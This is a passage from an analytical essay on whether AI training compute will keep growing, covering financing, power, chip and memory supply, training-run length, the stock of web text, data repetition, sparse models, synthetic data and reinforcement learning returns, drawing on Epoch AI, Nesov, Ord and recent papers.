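Further growth therefore has to be funded from savings, new shares or debt. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about 1.6 times the 2026 figure if the estimate covers the same companies. By Epoch AI's figures, performance per dollar has been improving 1.49-fold a year, so this much money would buy about 2.4 times as much new computing power as in 2026. Even a budget this large supports something closer to the third row of the table than the first.

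Borrowing has been easier than the cash figures would lead one to expect. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt that funds computing capacity for Anthropic, which announced the plan when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of that $30 billion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not cover. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

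The Information called capital the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies. Both views can be right, because smaller companies may not have a backer like Broadcom. The arrangement also shifts the risk without removing it. Google supports the matching data-centre loans, and its parent is now spending more cash than it takes in.

### When spending stops rising

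Nesov's case for a sharp slowdown starts from cost. Raw computing speed grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, between the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and the one planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Performance per dollar improved only about 1.4-fold a year, so the cost of a frontier training system rose about 2.35-fold a year. If that continues, a frontier system will cost about $140 billion in 2028 and about $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure borderline plausible and the second unaffordable unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

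Once spending stops rising, training compute grows only through improvements in chips, by 1.4-fold a year. Compute would grow about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until around 2050.

Commenters on the post disputed the 1.4-fold annual growth rate. One expected chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold, for a combined 1.56-fold. Another said systems could become cheaper if Nvidia's large profit margins shrank. Nesov replied that eliminating the margins would save only about 2.8 years. These objections change the date more than the conclusion, because even at 1.56-fold a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years, nearly three times as long as the first.

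The argument is weaker on when spending will stop rising. A $140 billion system looked extreme in early 2025, but four companies together are now spending five times that in a single year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88.1 billion in 2026, Finance.ua reports. But a $770 billion system would require one developer to put as much into one machine as those four companies spent on everything in 2026. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). One company's plan is weak evidence, but the timing matches Nesov's.

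AI developers have also increased their computing power by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled that year. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational computing power at the end of 2025. If their combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it will reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five.

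After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year. Even doubling would take spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of today's gross world product. Epoch thinks this is possible only if AI has dramatically accelerated economic growth. It still does not expect growth to stop abruptly, because even flat spending would add new chips every year and the total would keep growing for some time.

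### Power and places to build

A training run works best at one site because its chips constantly exchange results, and shorter connections are faster. The size of the largest data centre therefore matters more for training than the industry's total capacity. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months. Computing capacity has grown faster than power capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt.

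SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing power of any site, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It then expects growth to return to trend around the start of 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. Nesov's $140 billion system would equal about 15 million H100s. Even the growth phase of Nesov's scenario therefore requires a system about four times the size of Hyperion, although another year of growth at the recent pace would close most of that gap.

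Electricity slows construction because new power supply takes longer to build than data centres do. Large US power plants have taken two to six years to construct, according to Epoch AI. Developers therefore look for sites that already have a grid connection. Anthropic's data-centre partner, Fluidstack, is leasing 1.43 gigawatts at five sites from several developers, who had already secured power and permits. Capacity can still arrive late. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the expected $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered some cloud capacity late, 聯合新聞網 reports.

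A developer can also split a run between sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on different text, and the sites regularly combine their updates. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. Clusters can be next to each other, so these runs may not have been split between distant sites. Epoch AI describes networks of several separate campuses as still uncommon and proven only below frontier scale. If the method works at frontier scale, the total supply of power and chips will limit training runs, rather than the capacity of the largest single site.

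Local opposition to data centres, which reached US ballots in November 2026, can lead a town to refuse a permit. That blocks one project, but the developer can take the chips elsewhere. Finding a new site takes time, and the delay is longer if the site has no spare electricity. Opposition would noticeably slow the largest training runs only if it ruled out many of the few places that can supply a gigawatt.

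### Chips and memory

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI says growth may have slowed further, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Part of the growth so far came from existing factories. In the discussion under Nesov's post, one commenter estimated that AI chips used only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so output could rise as TSMC switched lines from other products. Once those lines have been switched, making more chips requires upgrading factories or building new ones. An upgrade takes about two years, because the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory takes four to five years, including permits.

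Each AI chip also needs fast memory mounted beside it, so a memory shortage holds up finished processors. Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That could reflect scarcity or chips that carry more memory. Rental prices suggest some kind of scarcity, because an hour on a GPU (the type of chip that Nvidia sells) cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. Higher prices slow growth even when chips are available, since the same budget buys less computation.

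Having more chip suppliers eases the limit on training compute somewhat. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. Most of the increase came from shipping about 65% more chips, and the rest came from faster chips. One quarter is too short to establish a trend. TPUs also need advanced factories and fast memory, so a second designer relieves a shortage of Nvidia's chips more than a shortage of factory capacity or memory.

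### Longer waits for larger steps

Construction times could slow growth even with plenty of money and materials. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because they don't know what it will earn, but will pay for a tenfold increase, wait for it to be built, see how the resulting models sell and then decide on the next.

Larger amounts of computing power take longer to obtain. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and a very large site with its own power plant takes two to three. An order of around $300 billion is big enough to require new chip factories. Epoch's rule of thumb is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting.

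If investors take one tenfold step at a time, compute grows tenfold a year when each step takes one year, 3.2-fold when it takes two, 2.2-fold when it takes three, and 1.8-fold when it takes four. Epoch applied its rule to OpenAI, whose computing equipment was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. A simple extrapolation put a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and accounting for the longer waits moved the estimate to about 2035.

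So far the evidence is mixed. Gigawatt sites take about two years, as Epoch assumed. But spending hasn't slowed. In November 2026 Epoch AI put growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Investors also seem willing to commit before they see returns, since lenders arranged much of Anthropic's debt before its revenue jumped. Epoch's 2025 argument cited Hyperion as an example of a four-to-five-year wait, but Epoch's data now shows it reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two years earlier than that argument assumed. I think the mechanism is real, but each tenfold increase seems to add less than a year of delay.

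Developers have other ways to save time. xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has the money. Developers can also give training a larger share of the chips they already have. Epoch expected this shift to sustain fivefold growth in training compute for another year or two, after which keeping that pace would require total compute to grow faster.

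### How long a run can last

Developers could get more compute from the same chips by running them for longer. But they have an economic reason to limit the length of each training run, because a run that starts later can use better equipment.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date. A run of t years uses the chips, methods and budget available t years before that date. If these together improve by a factor of G per year, the value of the run is proportional to

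t × G^(−t)

which is greatest when t = 1/ln(G). With chips improving 1.49-fold a year and nothing else changing, the best length is 2.5 years. If better methods also tripled the value of each FLOP every year, it would drop to eight months, and if budgets doubled as well, to five and a half. (The tripling and doubling are round numbers for illustration.)

Epoch AI treats one year as the practical maximum length of a training run, although its most aggressive scenario puts the maximum at six months. If the trend since 2020 continued, frontier runs would reach a year in March 2029, with a 90% range from February 2028 to November 2030. Training compute would then grow about 3.2-fold a year, down from 4.8-fold, unless developers added hardware faster, which the shortages described above make difficult.

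The formula suggests that if chips, methods and budgets improve more slowly, G falls and longer runs become worthwhile. A slowdown in spending would therefore be partly offset by a one-time gain in compute from longer runs. Epoch allows for this and moves the date to 2031 if runs can last up to three years.

Using more chips instead of training for longer eventually lowers utilisation, because each chip gets a smaller part of the calculation and spends more of its time waiting for data from the others. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this starts at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch considered feasible by 2030. Developers can delay it by processing more text before each update of the weights, which gives every chip more work between exchanges of data.

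The "latency wall" is harder to get around. Updates have to happen in order, because each one starts from the weights that the last one produced, and each takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. This limits the number of updates in a training run of fixed length. Epoch places the limit at 2 × 10^31 FLOP, 40,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. Training compute would reach it in 6.6 years if it grew fivefold a year, and in 11.6 years if it grew 2.5-fold. Larger batches of text per update might raise the limit.

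### Deliberate limits

Developers can also choose to pause training. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to pace frontier development. A pause of a few weeks has little effect on the growth of compute because data center construction continues, and the developer may have more chips when training resumes.

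A lasting agreement to cap the size of training runs could hold compute level even if money, power and chips were all available, whereas none of the shortages described here is likely to stop its growth. The forecast's first claim would then be true for a reason unrelated to returns, because developers would be giving up larger models that they could have built and sold.

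## Whether training text will run out

A larger training run needs more text as well as more chips. A developer without new text can only spend extra compute on a bigger model. In the Chinchilla formula, a bigger model lowers the part of the reducible loss that depends on model size, but not the part that depends on the amount of training data.

The table uses the corrected constants to compare a developer who has unlimited text with one limited to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens.

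| Pretraining compute | Reducible loss, text grows with the model | Reducible loss, text fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 10 times as much | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| 100 times as much | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.046 | 0.083 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.075 |

With fixed text, a thousandfold increase in compute helps only about as much as a 36-fold increase with enough text.

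The formula probably understates the problem for big models. It implies that a shortage of text raises every model's loss by the same amount, whatever its size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million tokens, and found that the shortage raised loss more in larger models. A small model can't learn everything even in the smaller dataset, so it gains little from the larger one. The team's formula links the two parts of the loss, and it predicted the results on the largest dataset with about a fifth of the first formula's error. Even with this formula, loss can't fall below a certain level when the amount of text is fixed.

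### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They started with Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion pages. Pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, average about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and four bytes make roughly one token, so the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they reached a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. A separate estimate, based on how much internet users write, put the whole web at 3,100 trillion tokens, including pages that search engines can't reach.

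From filtering experiments, the team estimated that 10% to 40% of web text was good enough to train on after removing duplicates. It then multiplied the stock by three to five, because a developer can train on the same text more than once. With middle values for both adjustments, the 510 trillion tokens become about 100 trillion usable tokens, equivalent to about 400 trillion with repetition.

The team compared this stock with two projections of demand. In one, training datasets kept growing at their historical rate of 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens. The other was based on how much text compute-optimal models would need as compute grew. The median estimate for when a single training run would use the whole stock was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers trained smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, the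 stock would be fully used a year earlier.

The projected range has now begun, but the 2028 date is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper projected that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The revision counts more text as usable because researchers had found that well-filtered web pages can train better models than hand-picked collections. The date also depends on compute, so a compute ceiling would postpone the shortage. Training runs would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, in mid-2028 if training compute grew fivefold a year from mid-2025, and in mid-2030 if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

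Published dataset sizes followed the trend while companies disclosed them. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion in 2025. At that rate of growth, datasets would reach around 130 trillion tokens by late 2026, more than the estimated 100 trillion good tokens. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish these figures for their largest models, so outsiders can't check whether their datasets are growing this fast. New human writing is also getting harder to pick out. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that AI has produced over half of newly published online content since January 2025.

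### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition is worth. They trained about 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text, and fitted this formula:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. R* sets how fast repetition loses value, and the fit put it at about 15. At that value, four passes over 100 trillion tokens are worth about 370 trillion fresh ones, 16 passes are worth about 1,050 trillion, and no number of passes is worth more than 1,600 trillion. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters had only 0.5% higher loss when trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens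 than when trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. The team also found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of text, even on tests of ordinary language.

The formula leaves out overfitting. After enough passes, a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues observed this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), where they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens. With standard settings, extra passes eventually raised the loss, and so did extra parameters.

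Their main remedy was weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training to make memorising harder. The larger models did best with about 30 times the usual amount. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the standard method would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match a single 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with the stronger weight decay, and 3.75 times as much to match five of them together. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

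Xu and colleagues also trained models on text with random tokens hidden, in addition to ordinary training. Combined with strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The largest model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing gets 50%. Other researchers had reported that diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, make better use of scarce text than ordinary models. Xu and colleagues found that most of this advantage disappeared once the ordinary models had strong weight decay too.

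These savings took over 5,000 times the compute of a single compute-optimal pass. Kim's best group had five models, each with about 140 times as many parameters as would be compute-optimal for 200 million tokens, and each made at least eight passes over the data. Epoch AI thought a training run 400 times larger than Grok 4's might be feasible by 2030, so frontier developers could achieve only part of this saving. No one has shown that it carries over to their scale, either. Kim and colleagues saw similar savings up to 1.6 billion tokens, but 100 trillion is about 60,000 times more.

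### Why sparse models need more text

Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many small networks, called experts. The model can therefore store a lot in its total parameters while using only some of them, the active parameters, on any one token. Because training compute depends on the active parameters, inactive experts add almost nothing to it.

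*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared such models at fixed training budgets. Sparser models, which used a smaller share of their experts for each token, could reach lower loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so the same budget could train them on more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at five budgets.

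In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argues from these results that text will run short sooner than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. He reads from one of Abnar's charts that a model using one expert in 32 needs six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Meta had measured a best ratio of about 40 for its largest Llama 3 model, so Nesov multiplies 40 by six to get 240. At the same compute, a ratio of 240 requires about 3.5 times as many tokens as a ratio of 20, because the number of tokens rises with the square root of the ratio.

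The ratio of 240 is a guess about runs far larger than anyone has tested. Abnar's largest budget was 10^21 FLOP, and Nesov applies the result to a run four million times larger. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments the best ratio rose with the number of experts, but less steeply at larger budgets. The best ratio for a frontier model could therefore be well below 240.

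Nesov expects repetition to fill some of the gap, relying on Muennighoff's finding that about five passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text. Muennighoff tested dense models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on sparse models with up to 1 billion active and 8.5 billion total parameters. The smallest dense models could be trained for eight passes with little harm, while the performance of sparse models with as many active parameters began to decline at four passes and was worse than that of the dense ones at 32. The damage depended on total parameters, which is a problem for very large sparse models. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training helped a lot, but nothing fully matched fresh text. The sparse models still outperformed the dense ones up to 16 passes, so a developer short of text need not give them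 up.

Other studies found less harm from repeating data. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) found only a slight loss in sparse models with about 3 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that scarce text can usefully be repeated many more times when it is mixed with plenty of other text. Jha and colleagues saw some of this benefit when they mixed academic papers with web pages, but not when they mixed in code. A developer would also repeat the best sources many times and the poor ones once or not at all, which should work better than repeating everything equally.

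### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained on such output may lose the rarer parts of human writing, and the text may become more uniform with each generation of models.

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. Mixing the two can speed up training, sometimes five- to tenfold, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. Purely synthetic training has worked for small models and narrow tasks. The Index gives a more positive assessment of synthetic data in post-training.

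Kim's team got a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They had a 300-million-parameter model write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens of real text. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the real text alone. Xu and colleagues also describe 2026 work in which training on rephrased documents lowered the loss on real web text.

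Both findings can be right because the comparisons differ. The Index compares synthetic text with real text, while Kim's experiment tests whether synthetic text helps once the real text has run out, which is the situation a developer would face. The generated text added no new facts, but it helped the second model learn more from the facts in the original, so it is best thought of as another way to use more compute in place of more text. Mathematics and programming are different because software can check the answers, so a model can add correct solutions that nobody had written down.

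Developers can also choose their text more carefully. The Index reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with about one-ninetieth of the parameters, and credits data selection. However, on the one benchmark the Index charts, a mathematics competition, Olmo scored well below Grok 4, at 78% to 93%.

### What a large run would need

At a fixed ratio r of tokens to active parameters, a compute-optimal run of C FLOP uses

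D = √(rC/6)

tokens. The table below applies this to a dense model with r = 20 and to Nesov's sparse model with r = 240. It assumes that all the compute goes into pretraining, that the ratio stays the same at every scale, and that the developer does not use extra text to make a smaller, cheaper model. For the supply, it assumes 100 trillion good tokens, all available to one developer, with no private text, synthetic text, images or video.

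| Training compute | Tokens, dense model | Passes over the stock | Tokens, sparse model | Passes over the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 0.4 | 141 trillion | 1.4 |
| 5 × 10^27 | 129 trillion | 1.3 | 447 trillion | 4.5 |
| 5 × 10^28 | 408 trillion | 4 | 1,414 trillion | 14 |
| 2 × 10^29 | 816 trillion | 8 | 2,828 trillion | 28 |

If repetition starts to hurt at four passes, the sparse model reaches that point at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP and the dense model at about 5 × 10^28. These are 8 and 100 times Grok 4's compute, both well below Epoch AI's figure of 400 times. If compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs should now be getting close to 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

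Past that point the returns decline gradually. By Muennighoff's formula, 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens are worth about 980 trillion fresh tokens. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, the sparse run at 5 × 10^28 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one trained with two-thirds of the compute and unlimited text. At 2 × 10^29 FLOP, that fraction would be a little under half for the sparse run and about four-fifths for the dense run. The sparse figures are probably too optimistic, given what Jha and colleagues found.

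The size of the stock of training text is the weakest assumption. The tokens a training run needs grow with the square root of its compute, so if the stock were four times larger, the shortage would begin at runs using 16 times as much compute, or a sixteenth as much if it were four times smaller. The range Villalobos and colleagues give includes both sizes.

### Why developers look for private data

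A shortage of text can put a ceiling on the size of training runs by making larger ones a poor investment, even while chips, electricity and money are still available. A developer who found more good text could raise that ceiling.

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that paying ten million people to type new training text all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They estimate that images and video would not prevent a shortage either. Private text is more plentiful. They think that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that using all this text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt that this is realistic, because it would gravely violate users' privacy, much of the writing is poor, and competing companies own the text.

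Companies have begun with text they can license. Amazon agreed in May 2025 to pay for training on New York Times articles, and Meta was reportedly talking to news organisations, according to Stanford HAI. Developers can also train on pooled conversations with their users.

All of these sources would go into a general model that every customer receives, so the search for private data does not by itself support the forecast's third claim. One user's files contain far too little text to matter for pretraining. Suppose an accounting firm has 100 employees who each write 2,000 words every working day. They would produce about 60 million tokens a year, and it would take 1.6 million such firms to produce 100 trillion tokens in a year.

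## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A developer who runs short of text can still train a model on its own attempts at problems, as long as software can check the answers. Since late 2024, this kind of reinforcement learning has produced much of the progress that people had expected from larger pretraining runs. It also teaches models to reason for much longer, which takes more compute every time someone asks a question.

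### Attempt, score, update

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical reinforcement learning setup. Each round starts with 48 mathematics problems. The model makes 16 attempts at each, with up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution. Software then compares the final answers with the known ones. In the simplest scheme, a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

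The training software judges each attempt against the others at the same problem. GRPO, the method in the Chinese company DeepSeek's recipe, gives an attempt with score r an "advantage" of

(r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable.

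If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Hard problems therefore need more attempts. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem has an 8% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and a 92% chance in 512.

When reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, nobody has to write out reasoning for the model to copy. Training reinforces whatever came before correct answers. If attempts that double-check a step or try a second approach succeed more often, the model learns to do these things more often, and its attempts grow longer. Khatri and colleagues had to cut long attempts short because excessive length makes training unstable.

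Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation relative to how much the model learns. One round can produce 11 million tokens but only 768 scores, whereas pretraining provides a correct answer for every token. Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

### Thinking longer about one question

A trained reasoning model can use more or less computation to answer a question. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with a chart of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The score rose from about 20% to about 80% as inference compute increased 100-fold.

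Each tenfold increase in inference compute added roughly 30 points, so a linear rise in the score requires exponentially more compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute force can produce the same kind of line. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. But brute force needs a way to recognise the right attempt, and a user who could do that easily might not need the model. A reasoning model has to settle on one answer itself.

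### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long reinforcement learning run from its early part. They fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of new problems the model solves after C units of training compute, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the value at which it levels off. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the team's best recipe, B was about 2, which means the model has 20% of its total gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

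Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which the team held back 1,000 for testing. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half. The best recipe had a plateau of 0.61.

The plateau depended on several choices. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and changing the update formula also raised it substantially. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a higher plateau, and so did larger batches. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Most other details, such as how to average the errors, mainly changed how quickly the model approached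 its plateau.

Some of these gains may be available only once. When the team removed ingredients one at a time from the finished recipe, the plateau hardly changed, even for ingredients that had made a large difference to a weaker recipe. Larger models and longer attempts seem to raise the plateau more dependably, and both require more compute.

The curve describes one model trained on one set of problems, so a plateau does not mean that reinforcement learning can produce no further gains. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found a similar limit in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three small models. With more compute, it was better to make more attempts per problem, but only up to a point. They tried up to 2,048 attempts, but going beyond 512 did not help, and on hard problems the benefit stopped at fewer attempts. They argue that this limit is expected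 when the model and the problems stay the same. To keep improving results, a developer needs new problems or a better base model.

### What later studies add

Work from 2026 makes the plateau look harder to measure. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* both point out that the curve flattens only late in a very long run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also fitted a simpler formula with no plateau, in which the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. This formula and the one with a plateau both matched the data almost perfectly. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. A short run therefore can't show where a model will level off or whether it is close to doing so.

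Researchers also disagree about which choices raise the plateau. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists training data, checker quality, context length and model design as the choices that do. It says numerical precision and the update formula mostly affect speed, although Khatri and colleagues saw both raise the plateau of their weaker recipe. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) gives a mathematical model of why the gains level off.

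The results on pretraining matter most for the forecast. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's pretraining loss predicts its score after reinforcement learning better than it predicts its score before. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size grows with the reinforcement learning budget. The benefits of better pretraining may therefore appear only after good post-training. This could partly explain why GPT-4.5 disappointed people, since Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that OpenAI had not applied reinforcement learning to it very effectively.

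### Ord's case that the returns are poor

A second chart in OpenAI's o1 announcement plotted AIME scores against reinforcement learning compute. A 100-fold increase in compute raised the score from about 33% to about 66%, a slope roughly half that of the inference chart. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute.

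Ord checked this rule against later models. A chart for o3, o1's successor, showed the score on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI said that o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. By Ord's rule, that tenfold increase should improve scores about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens, and OpenAI's charts of score against tokens show roughly that improvement. The charts also show that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on a coding test and a science test, which would fit the rule if GPT-5 had used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o3.

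Developers accepted such poor returns because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds to the total training bill.

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pretraining compute | After a tenfold increase | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1-fold |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5-fold |
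| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2-fold |

Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought in October 2025 that the other leading developers were not far behind, and that after one more tenfold increase, further gains would be expensive. He estimated that matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which nobody could afford starting from that level.

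The evidence for these ratios is thin. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI removed the compute figures from its axes, so Ord had to read slopes from a few unlabelled points. Methods also change, and Epoch notes that performance rose more than twice as steeply with the recipe of Khatri and colleagues as with GRPO. If o1's slope doubled, reinforcement learning would return about as much per tenfold increase in compute as inference does, and the 10,000-fold figure would fall to about 100-fold. But the recipe showed this advantage at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not fully carry over.

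Released models are also hard to compare because a new model may have a better base, different post-training and different test settings as well as more reinforcement learning. That doesn't always count against Ord. If o3 had a slightly better base model than o1, as Redwood Research thinks, comparing them gives reinforcement learning too much credit. The GPT-5 comparison adds very little because OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 used, and the tenfold figure is the increase that Ord's rule would require.

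### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord also tried to separate the gains from reinforcement learning at a fixed length of reasoning from the gains from longer reasoning. He compared two Anthropic models, Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths and measured how far below it Sonnet 3.6 fell. He counted that gap as the benefit of training, and the further rise along the line as the benefit of longer reasoning.

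| Test | Points gained at the same length | Further points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

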